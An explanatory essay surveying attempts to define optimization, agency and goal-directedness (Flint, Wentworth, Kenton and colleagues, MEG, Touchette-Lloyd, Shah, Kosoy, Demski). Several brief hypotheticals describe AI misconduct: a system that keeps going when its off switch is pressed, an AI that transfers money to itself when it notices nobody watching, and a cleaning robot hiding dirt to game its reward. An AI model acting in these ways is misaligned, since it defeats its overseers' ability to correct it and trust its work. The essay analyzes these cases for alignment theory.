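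This is consistent because the theorem counts only what the optimizer changes. The server and the laws that let the code run are the same in both cases, so their contribution does not count towards the sender's bits. A low score is therefore no evidence of safety, because the theorem limits how precisely someone can steer the world but not how much damage they can do.

### Bacteria, rocks and poor players

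A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* doubted that agents always optimize distant things, since bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of food and eat it on the spot. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* does this. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and if it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This brings the bacteria in a tray to a sugar cube fairly quickly. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are ordinary dynamical systems with no variable for a goal. Wentworth replied to the commenter that a bacterium optimizes its own future state, which is far away in time from its present decision.

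This reply also makes a rock an optimizer, because a rock's present state strongly influences its future state. The rock tomorrow will be almost a perfect copy of the rock today. Another reader recalled a story about John von Neumann, who supposedly remarked that atoms do extremely well if evolution is about passing one's information into the future. Wentworth granted that a rock arguably optimizes itself but found this uninteresting, because a rock thrown into a room leaves the room much as it was, whereas a person may tidy it. That is a sensible reason to exclude the rock, but it relies on effects outside the object, while his defence of the bacterium relies on the bacterium's effects on itself.

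A rock can also have distant effects if a person presses buttons according to its internal state, an example from the same commenter who raised the bacteria. Drawing the boundary around either the rock or the person alone seems wrong, but drawing it around both seems odd when the person is clearly in charge. Wentworth replied that his essay gives only some necessary conditions for being an optimizer and doesn't try to settle which boundaries are most natural. Under his account, a proposed agent whose influence fades can therefore be ruled out, but lasting influence isn't enough to show that something is an optimizer.

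Shimi thought that Wentworth had avoided the hard cases. It is easy to tell a person from a rock, but much harder to recognize goals in something that pursues them badly, or in an unfamiliar system about which there is little data. The number of surviving bits doesn't show whether a chess player was trying to win, because a player who loses every game through terrible moves may influence the final position as much as one who always wins. Shimi also asked whether treating the surviving summary as the agent's observations assumes that the agent already has the right concepts. He suggested that the agent might observe only part of the summary.

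Wentworth says that an agent that cares only about things right beside it, and has no use for anything distant even as a means, will stay in its tiny corner of the universe, and that he probably does not care about it. His focus on distance therefore partly selects for systems that matter to people, which makes it better suited to studying dangerous AI than to building a general theory of goals.

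Another commenter said Wentworth's account left out long exchanges, in which an agent and its environment repeatedly respond to each other. Wentworth agreed that a model of agency needs them and proposed an optimizer that both transmits and receives. *Distributed Decisions* also lets an optimizer and its target affect each other. The theorem about bits does not cover such exchanges, because it requires each layer to depend only on the one before. An agent that checks the noisy digit halfway and corrects it can raise the number of bits again.

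### What happens after a disturbance

Wentworth's essay doesn't address robustness to changes in the environment, the condition that Flint makes central. In his answer about the rock and the person, Wentworth acknowledges this omission, calls robustness a necessary condition, and says that a rock looks unlike an optimizer because it lacks it. Robustness separates the rock from the bacterium better than distance does, because bacteria swim to the sugar cube's new position if someone moves it, while a chipped rock stays chipped.

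Robustness is hard to add to Wentworth's account, because a system that recovers from disturbances also erases outside influence. For example, suppose a rule repeatedly halves a whole number from 0 to 7, rounding down, until it reaches 0. An optimizer sets the starting number to 7, while in the reference case all eight numbers are equally likely.

| Steps | Possible values in the reference case | Bits by which the rule has narrowed them | Bits of the optimizer's influence that remain |
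|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

By Flint's definition, the machine that follows the rule is an optimizing system, and the narrowing grows as it runs. By Wentworth's measure, whoever chose the 7 loses one bit of influence at every step. Someone who places a ball on the left side of a valley instead of the right also loses influence, since the ball ends up at the bottom either way.

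The two accounts therefore agree best about an optimizer that corrects for disturbances while acting on things that don't correct for them. Flint's robot, for example, finds its way to the vase even if someone moves the furniture, and the vase stays where the robot puts it.

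## Can the agent be found again inside the whole system?

In Flint's example of the robot and the vase, anyone can see which part does the optimizing. His notion of duality suggests a way to find that part without knowing it in advance, because the optimizing part of such systems tends to be fragile. An observer could disturb each part in turn and look for one where tiny disturbances stop the system from reaching its target. That part would be the engine, and the sturdier remainder would be the object it works on.

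Wentworth's counterexample is an AI that is robust to damage. Suppose three computers run the robot's program, and the robot does whatever at least two of them choose. Flipping a bit in one computer, or even smashing that computer, no longer stops the robot. The vase may now be the most fragile part, because dropping it once ends the task for good, and the test would then identify the vase as the engine. The test is least reliable for AIs that protect themselves well, which safety researchers would especially want to find.

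The test also picks out parts that nobody would call the optimizer. Cutting a robot's power cable stops it just as scrambling its code does, and losing a liver stops a person from earning money.

Another suggestion is to use information-theoretic measures of individuality. Roughly, a region scores high on these measures if its present state reveals a lot about its own future. They might make it possible to follow a boundary as matter passes through it. For example, they might track a glider in the Game of Life as it moves, whereas a mask marks it only at the start. But a rock's state today predicts its state tomorrow almost perfectly, so a high score can show that something is an individual without showing that it optimizes.

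### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it does not identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They doubt that retargetability can identify the agent either, because changing almost any part of a system changes the probabilities of its outcomes.

"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would have acted differently if its actions had influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit counts as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

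Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%.

Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They give each variable a "mechanism", the rule by which it depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual location of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse enough rounds to learn about the change, and records which other mechanisms change in response.

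| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | Right |

The mouse's rule responds to both of the other mechanisms, and neither of them responds to anything, so only the mouse's choice is a decision. A further experiment identifies the goal of that decision. If the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same in every square, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse's response to the cheese does not disappear in this way, because nothing further along the graph explains it, so the cheese counts as the goal. As a check, this response must disappear if the mouse's choice no longer has any effects.

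Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, which few real animals do. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same utility function, the procedure labels all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this, but the problem shows that a method for finding goals does not always find the boundaries between agents.

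### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater when a room is below 20 °C and switches it off when the room is warmer. The room, the heater and the thermostat together form an optimizing system in Flint's sense. If someone opens a window for a few minutes, the room returns to 20 °C.

To apply the new test, an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the air. When the room is at 18 °C, the thermostat switches the unit on as before and leaves it running as the room gets colder. The thermostat has not adapted, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have made it switch on above 20 °C instead, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

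Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Once training ends, the program's policy is usually fixed and will not adapt if its actions begin to have different effects, but retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. By the same reasoning, a tree would count as an agent only together with natural selection, which Flint left outside his sealed cube.

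This is an awkward answer to Filan's question about whether a trained network is itself an optimizer, because a frozen network that competently pursues a harmful goal is dangerous even if only its training counts as an agent. But some networks meet the criterion without retraining, such as one that detects during a task that its controls work backwards and changes its plan.

### Where the observer draws the border

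The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | What counts as the decision | What counts as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
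| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these descriptions is wrong. A designer did choose the blueprint, and someone who leaves out the blueprint can reasonably treat the choice of thermometer as the decision. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables.

Samengo (2017) reaches a similar view from physics in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. Because physical laws are reversible, a system can lose entropy only by passing information about its starting state to something outside it. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

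One example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. Once they are all on the left, the entropy of the gas has fallen by 100 bits, one for each molecule whose side was uncertain. Considered alone, the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule started. If the system includes the demon, the total entropy has not changed and the apparent goal is gone.

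Samengo holds that an observer can ascribe a goal to any subsystem whose entropy falls. That seems too broad, because a cup of hot coffee loses entropy as it cools, and nobody thinks the coffee is trying to reach room temperature. Samengo replies that observers ascribe purposes only when doing so helps them predict, usually because the real source of order is hidden or too complicated to follow. If the demon stopped working two days a week, "the gas wants to shrink" would be a poor prediction on those days, and an observer would need a better model. So the observer chooses the border, but how well that choice works depends on how the world behaves.

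Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to four conditions for being an agent: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behavior in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice. For instance, a learning program chooses its moves using a random-number generator, which an observer can place inside the agent or outside it. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting. A fixed policy that reacts differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself must change.

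Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically, without formally defining a frame or giving a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on the frame. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists can convert speeds between frames, and observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collided. Nobody can say yet whether agency works like this, because Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of frames to future work.

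Flint's approach also has this problem. It needs no boundary around an agent, but whether a satellite or a billiard table counts as an optimizing system depends on the choice of variables and target set.

### Scoring a suspected decision

MEG, a measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues, is partly a response to *Discovering Agents*. They point out that someone can draw a causal graph of the same mouse with or without the extra mechanism variables, and that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only when the graph includes them. MEG needs only an ordinary causal graph, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

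To calculate it, we choose a variable that might be a decision, list its n options, and propose a utility function U. We then predict each option with the probability

p(option) = e^(β · E[U | option]) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all n options)

Here E[U | option] is the expected utility of that option, given what the system observes. The number β represents how strongly the system responds to differences in utility. It is zero for random behavior and negative for behavior that avoids what U rewards. The score is

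MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of log₂ p(option taken) + log₂ n

The second term subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random. MacDermott and colleagues use this form for p because it is the most random behavior that achieves a given average utility. Using it therefore adds no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does.

For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69 if cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The expression then equals 2 for going towards the cheese and 1/2 for going away, which gives probabilities of 80% and 20% and the score of 0.28 bits. With several decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last one and adds up the scores.

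MacDermott and colleagues prove that the goal-directedness score is zero if the decision cannot affect the utility. They also prove that if some intermediate variables carry all of a decision's influence on a distant target, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, a system that pursues something next week must score at least as high for the variables that carry its influence tomorrow. The score therefore stays the same or falls with distance from the decision, much as bits of optimization do in Wentworth's theorem.

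If the target is a system's own behavior, any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score, even a rock. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and say that measuring how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it outputs would reveal little. They avoid the trivial result by choosing targets that exclude the system's actions, so whoever uses the measure must decide how far from the system the target should be.

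They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal in the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the program one extra square up. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored a program that played optimally against both the actual reward and the best utility function that a small neural network could find. The scores use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.

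| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the actual reward mostly fall as the task gets easier, although they rise slightly at the end. Many policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The scores in the last column stay high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves well. For the one-square goal, a perfect search should have scored at least 37.8, assuming the network could represent the actual reward. The search that was run scored only 34.3, because it guarantees only a lower bound.

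In the other experiment, the program made some of its moves at random. When 10% of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the utility function found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 70% both were close to zero. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a program that plays well 90% of the time. A likely reason is that some random moves near the cliff greatly reduce the reward, and a predictor based on skilful play gives them tiny probabilities.

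MEG also depends on what the system does in the situations it meets, not on how it would adapt to new ones. Suppose the rock in the pipe could have been any of eight sizes and only one would block the flow. If we treat its size as a decision, the rock scores the maximum of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The criterion in *Discovering Agents* rejects the rock because its size would not change if the pipe did. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG on altered versions of the environment might combine the two approaches, but leave this to future work.

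### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their cases against MEG vary in strength.

They begin by removing the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every strategy is then equally good, so they argue that the definition counts the mouse as directed towards the cheese and towards anything else it cannot influence. But under the formula, both moves have the same expected utility, so each gets a probability of one half whatever β is, and the score is zero. They accept this in a footnote but reply that zero is then the highest score available, so all behavior is equally goal-directed. However, zero is also the lowest possible score, so the result only means that no behavior here gives any evidence of pursuing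 cheese.

They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the answer in this case depends on what it means to affect a utility function. The theorem about decisions without influence covers only graphs with no causal path from the decision to the goal, and someone might reasonably draw a path from the mouse's move to the black hole. Whether or not the theorem applies, the score is again zero because both moves have the same expected utility.

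The case without cheese reveals a different weakness: a mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid scores zero, even though it may want cheese very much. This is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal, which also arises with the salmon whose home stream has dried up. MacDermott and colleagues partly anticipate it by warning that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show a lack of goal-directedness.

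In Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice that react to each other, each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits the use of MEG, since AI systems increasingly interact with people and with one another. But MEG could still be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

Their best argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and its moves in the original grid fit all three descriptions. Swapping the cheese for bread would rule out some of these descriptions, but there will always be finer distinctions that no experiment has tested. MacDermott and colleagues concede the same point when they say that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables.

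The score depends on the choice of variables and the class of utility functions, but two people who make the same choices will calculate the same number for the same mouse unless one of them makes a mistake. They can reasonably disagree about which variables to choose.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 very small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms to be recognizable. The evidence is thin, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal. They also acknowledge that the result might reflect the limits of the program reading the weights. They recommend running systems in realistic simulations and watching for features such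 as persistence, which is close to Flint's own test.

### Does strong optimization require an agent inside?

All these methods look for an agent by testing parts of a system or choosing variables. Another approach starts from the optimization and tries to prove that an agent must be present. Altair hoped to prove this for processes that succeed in many different worlds, and Garrabrant and Wentworth had discussed versions of this idea. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the missing theorem as one about internal structure (a world model and a search process) rather than behavior. The post offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did.

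Readers of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* tried to find strong optimizers without agent-like structure. One example was a nuclear bomb, which flattens a city whatever the city looks like but contains no model of it. One reply was that the theorem might require actions specific to the starting situation, which would exclude the bomb because it does the same thing everywhere. Another example was a computer that steers the world by exploiting some flaw. The reply was that this works only until somebody fixes the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would find another way.

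A large enough table is a harder case because it could list the right action for every possible sequence of observations and would need no search. But for 100 yes-or-no observations it would have about 10³⁰ entries, so a theorem could probably exclude it by limiting the system's size.

The nearest existing result is a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd from 2004, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains with this problem in mind. Let X be the starting state of an environment, A the action that a controller takes, and Y the state that results. The theorem is

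H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The left side is the reduction in entropy. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which measures how much the action depends on what the controller observed. B is the largest reduction that any "blind" controller, one that observes nothing, could achieve from any distribution of starting states.

Earplugs are a blind controller because they reduce noise without responding to it. Noise-cancelling headphones detect the incoming sound and produce its inverse, so their output carries a lot of information about it. Some environments also reduce entropy without a controller, which is why the theorem needs B. For example, a rule that halves a number until it reaches 0 removes 3 bits.

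The proof starts by fixing the action. The controller can then do no better than a blind one, so the entropy falls by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B. The starting entropy H(X) is greater than H(X|A) by exactly I(X;A), and the final entropy H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Combining these gives the theorem. *Proof Explained*, a sequel, also works through the proof and some examples.

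The first post illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, with all 32 equally likely, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise the output is the computer's string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A blind player's best strategy is to pick any string except 00000 and enter it every time. A player who can see the first few digits copies them and fills in 1s for the rest. For this game B, the largest reduction in uncertainty a blind strategy can achieve, is 1 bit. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, and no blind strategy can reduce it by more. Any reduction above 1 bit therefore proves that the player observed something.

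| Digits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction | Information the reduction proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | None |
| 1 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits | None |
| 2 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits | None |
| 3 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits | None |
| 4 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |

The bound is correct but loose. A player who sees three digits uses 3 bits of information, but the output does not prove that they saw anything. A player who sees the whole string can also waste that information by entering its exact opposite, which never matches, so the entropy stays at 5 bits.

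B causes more trouble when the aim is to raise expected utility instead of lowering entropy. Suppose the task is to open a combination lock. The best blind case, which sets B, is someone who always tries 4071 on a lock that happens to open with 4071. Someone who reads the combination first can't do better than that, so the corresponding inequality can never prove that anyone observed anything.

Having mutual information is also much weaker than having a world model. Noise-cancelling headphones have plenty of mutual information but don't plan. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats it as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. The theorem also assumes a division between controller and environment, because X and A are separate variables from the start.

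More recent theorems deal more directly with world models. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, they and their colleagues proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals over many steps. Anyone who can set such an agent's goals can estimate the environment's probabilities from its choices, and the estimates improve as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals.

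The mouse on the ice illustrates the method. Suppose a capable agent in the mouse's position can aim for one of two results: moving as it chose on at most k of its next 100 attempts, or on more than k. If each attempt has a 75% chance of going as chosen, an agent that picks the likelier result will choose "more than k" when k is 74 and "at most k" when k is 75. An observer can infer the 75% from where the agent's choice switches, without looking inside the agent.

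This is why the theorem does not solve the agent structure problem. It shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that some part of the agent stores the model or searches through it. It also covers only systems that accept many different goals, and it assumes a list of actions and a boundary between the agent and its environment. Flint's tree has no list of actions and no way to accept new goals, so the theorem does not apply to it.

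## Which distinctions used in alignment survive without the agent?

Alignment researchers describe most of the dangers they worry about in terms of agents and their goals. Soon after Flint published his essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah tried in a comment to restate these ideas using only Flint's terms. He restated some of them well but found no way to express others.

Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target set. For example, the environment might be a workshop with timber and tools, and the target set might be the states in which the workshop contains a finished chair. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set. The faster and more robustly the system reaches the target set, the better the object performs. The more tasks an object can solve, and the more varied they are, the more general its intelligence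 is. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a program whose intelligence is at least as general as a person's.

Shah limits this to "interesting" tasks such as building a chair, without defining the word. Even so, accounting software counts as an optimizing AI, because the software and an accountant together move the books towards the correct figures. Shah suggests requiring the system to withstand changes in the person's behavior. The software then no longer qualifies, because the books go wrong if the accountant types random numbers. But the requirement also seems to wrongly exclude a robot that builds whatever chair its owner describes, since the robot would fail if the owner talked nonsense.

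Flint liked the account of generality but pointed out that the object has to receive the task somehow. If someone types new coordinates into a robot's memory each time it has to move a vase, strictly speaking, a slightly different object solves each task. He proposed treating the robot as a function that takes a goal and returns the object that pursues it.

Shah argues for AI risk without claiming anything about what an AI wants. As AIs become more general, people will give them more valuable tasks, and the systems that contain them will withstand more kinds of perturbation. Pressing the off switch is also a perturbation, so people might build a system that heads for a state nobody intended and keeps going when they try to stop it.

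The step about the switch is weak because a system that withstands one kind of perturbation may not withstand another. Flint's ball recovers from a shove but not from a change in the shape of its valley. A capable planner might well treat the switch as one more obstacle, but that depends on how the AI works inside, which Flint's definition leaves out.

Shah also restated the worry that training might produce an unplanned optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained network is itself an optimizer. Shah argued that deep learning could reach general intelligence only through mesa-optimization. Training a separate network for every task would need far too much data, because each would have to learn how the world works from scratch, so training would have to produce a single system that can handle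 new tasks.

A commenter imagined a possible exception, in which a huge network learns to predict real-world data and a small interface consults it about each new task, so that only the two together would solve tasks. Shah replied that the pair mattered as a whole, and that Shah usually used "mesa-optimization" to mean only that running the trained network carries out reasoning. Shah thought it an advantage that this approach made little use of ideas such as search or an internal objective.

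### Goals that are not destinations

Shah could not restate outer alignment or intent alignment without an agent. Outer alignment means that the objective engineers use in training matches what they want. If they reward a cleaning robot for leaving no visible dirt, it may learn to push the dirt under a rug. The failure is a mismatch between the reward and what the engineers want, and neither is a state that the robot's surroundings move towards. Shah took this as a sign that outer alignment might be less important than people thought.

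Intent alignment, an idea Shah and Flint credit to the researcher Paul Christiano, means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. Flint deliberately left motives out of his terms, which describe where a system goes, and Shah called this a drawback. Altair, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, similarly thought that defining "trying" takes so much extra machinery that the result is no longer the same thing as optimization.

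Shah did find a version of inner alignment, which usually means that a trained network's own objective matches the one used to train it. In Shah's version, the AI and its user together form an optimizing system for doing what the user wants. Flint suggested starting with a system that contains a person pursuing a goal. An AI is then inner-aligned if adding it leaves the target set unchanged but makes the system reach it faster or more robustly. One merit of this test is that an AI fails it by talking its user into wanting something else.

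The test fails when the person cannot reach the goal alone. Suppose a man wants to replace a light bulb but cannot climb a ladder. Without help, the room stays in states with a dead bulb. A robot that replaces the bulb moves the room to a different target set, so the robot is misaligned by this test. Flint could define the target as the states the man would bring about if he could climb, but that requires knowing what the man wants, which watching the room does not reveal.

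Flint suggested that an intent-aligned AI is an inner-aligned AI with some of the robustness removed. It would achieve the person's goal in many benign environments but might fail after unlikely mistakes, in unusual conditions or near another powerful basin of attraction. Suppose two AIs each succeed in 990 of 1,000 situations. In the other ten, the first fails because it misreads its instructions, and the second because it notices that nobody is watching and transfers money to itself. Both could meet Flint's description, although only the first is trying to help.

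An observer who knew about the ten failures could still distinguish the two AIs in Flint's terms. The first AI's failures would probably end in many different ways, while the second's would all end with the money in one place, which suggests a second target set with its own basin. But finding those ten situations in advance is difficult. Flint thought, and Shah agreed, that his suggestion did not capture the spirit of Christiano's idea, which he took to be about looking inside an AI and understanding its goals.

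### Optimization plus learning

In a review of Flint's essay, Kosoy called the definition a useful perspective but not especially novel, because it is close to the textbook definition of an attractor. Flint had acknowledged the connection but wondered whether dynamical systems theory covers systems that settle in some respects and not in others. Kosoy answered that this is completely standard. For example, the attractor of a marble in a long gutter is a line instead of a point.

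Kosoy also considered the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin still moves toward the target. That is true if the basin includes every variable that someone could disturb. If the basin covers only a ball's position, reshaping the ball into a cube is not a move within the basin, so the clause adds a condition.

Kosoy's main objection was that Flint had not explained how agents differ from other optimizing systems. For Kosoy, agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. A theory of "optimization risk" that left out learning would have to include pandemics (because bacteria optimize for infection), runaway global warming, and the possibility that a particle accelerator sets off an expanding bubble that destroys the vacuum we live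 in. Each of these needs a different remedy than a dangerous AI does.

Flint's breadth of basin captures part of what Kosoy wants. An ordinary thermostat fails if an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the air. A controller that detects the temperature moving the wrong way and reverses its rule will bring the room to 20 °C with either kind of heater. If the configuration space includes the heater's wiring, the controller that learns has the wider basin. But a wide basin doesn't require learning, since the metal bar has a huge one and doesn't learn.

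Shah's generality separates AI from pandemics better. A bacterium may spread through many populations but solves only one task, and a warming climate also heads in one direction, whereas an AGI would solve thousands of unrelated tasks. However, generality requires an object that can be moved from one environment to another, and no such object exists for the climate. Dovetail's glossary page *Optimization* similarly lists robustness and retargetability among the measures available only when a system contains an optimizer, which requires attributing the optimization to a particular region.

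Learning is not a sharp dividing line either, because a population of bacteria that evolves resistance to drugs its ancestors never met resembles a learner. Whether the category is too broad depends on its use. Flint wanted a way to think about anything that could push life on Earth out of its basin, including a pandemic. Someone deciding how to make an AI safe needs Kosoy's narrower category, because vaccines and emission limits do not help with a system that can work out how people will respond to it.

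Kosoy's objection also applies to Flint's hope of avoiding the puzzles about embedded agents, such as Emmy's trouble comparing the five-dollar bill with the ten. Flint suggested that these puzzles come from taking the optimizer as the starting point. Kosoy thinks the whole difficulty is defining how something can learn about a world it is part of, and that a definition without learning cannot help. Describing Emmy and her room as a single system may let us predict which bill she takes, but it doesn't give her a way to choose.

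### Between AI services and agents

Eric Drexler argued that the most economically important AI systems are services, not goal-directed agents. Building on this, Flint claimed that optimizing systems form a middle category, narrower than AI services but broader than goal-directed agents. A network that recognizes faces is an AI service but not an optimizing system, a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent, and a robot that takes a ball to a chosen place is an agent.

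The middle example does not fit, because a tree is not an AI. Another critic noted that almost any control system meets Flint's definition, and asked whether thermostats would then count as AI. The categories therefore overlap instead of sitting one inside another. Some agents also fall outside Flint's definition, such as a torpedo that pursues its target but does not tend towards it, because it overcorrects until it spins away.

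A commenter also doubted that the tree is so different from an agent. A tree grows towards light and water and drops its leaves as the seasons change, as if it were predicting winter and making decisions. Whether that makes it an agent depends on whether agent-like behavior requires an agent-like structure, which is an open question.

Kosoy asked for an example of an AI that optimizes but isn't an agent, and Flint's essay gives no clear one apart from simple numerical programs. Kosoy agreed that many dangerous systems weren't designed as agents, but thought they were dangerous because agency can arise in them anyway. If so, a separate category for optimizers that aren't agents would add little to the study of AI risk. The case for keeping it depends on whether a system can steer the world powerfully without the planning associated with agents.

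### Definitions that look inside

Ngo proposed defining optimization by what a system computes. This would exclude the black hole, the metal bar and the accounting software, because none of them uses abstractions to plan towards a goal. Ngo accepted that this first attempt was vague, preferring a vaguely right definition to a precisely wrong one.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo replaced this single test with six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions by their results), scale, coherence and flexibility. A system can have some of these and lack others, for example by planning skilfully without caring about anything on a large scale. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes that an intelligent agent's goal is like its model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls this idea inchoate and admits not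 knowing exactly what a world-model is. These proposals restore the distinction between wanting and causing that Flint's definition lacks, but nobody can yet apply them to a network as mechanically as one can push a ball and watch where it goes.

Hubinger and colleagues also defined optimizers by their internal workings, counting a system as one only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) questions this criterion and divides optimization into two kinds, selection and control.

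In selection, a process produces many candidates, scores each one, and keeps the best. Natural selection and a program that tries thousands of wing designs both work this way. In control, a process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile takes a single path, and each turn changes which turns are possible next. Selection is fairly straightforward to measure because the candidates and their scores can be compared. Measuring control requires imagining the paths the missile did not take, which raises the problem of the reference distribution again.

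The three definitions classify familiar systems differently.

| System | Optimizing system (Flint) | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Kind of optimization (Demski) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a bottle | No | No | Hardly any, since it has no real sensors or actuators |
| Thermostat and its room | Yes | No | Control |
| Tree | Yes | No | Control, like a very complex thermostat |
| Missile that steers by a formula | Yes | No | Control, with a simple model of the world |
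| Chess program in a match | Yes | Yes | Control that uses selection to choose moves |
| Program that improves its guess at √2 | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Program that solves for the minimum by algebra | No, if it runs once | No | Close to control |

The last conclusion extends Demski's argument. If testing a candidate takes so many resources that a search can't test any, it can only analyze the problem and commit to one answer, as the algebra program does. Demski regards this as pure control.

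Demski thought agent-like behavior probably begins somewhere below the chess program on this scale. A trained system could be more like a plant, pursuing an outcome through many feedback loops with no search and no single place that represents its target. It might be badly misaligned, but it would not secretly plan to betray its makers. Such a system is the best candidate for Flint's middle category and a partial answer to Kosoy. But nobody has shown how capable it could become before it needed to search.

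Demski also found no clean criterion for separating selection from control. Selection usually gets reliable feedback, but training a network is selection even though its feedback is noisy. A thermostat with perfect readings would still be a controller. Selection also usually cares only about the final result, but evolution produces organisms that must survive at every stage. Demski came to suspect that the distinction is between two ways of analyzing something. For example, a chess program can be viewed from inside as searching a tree of moves, or from outside as playing a single game against a real opponent.

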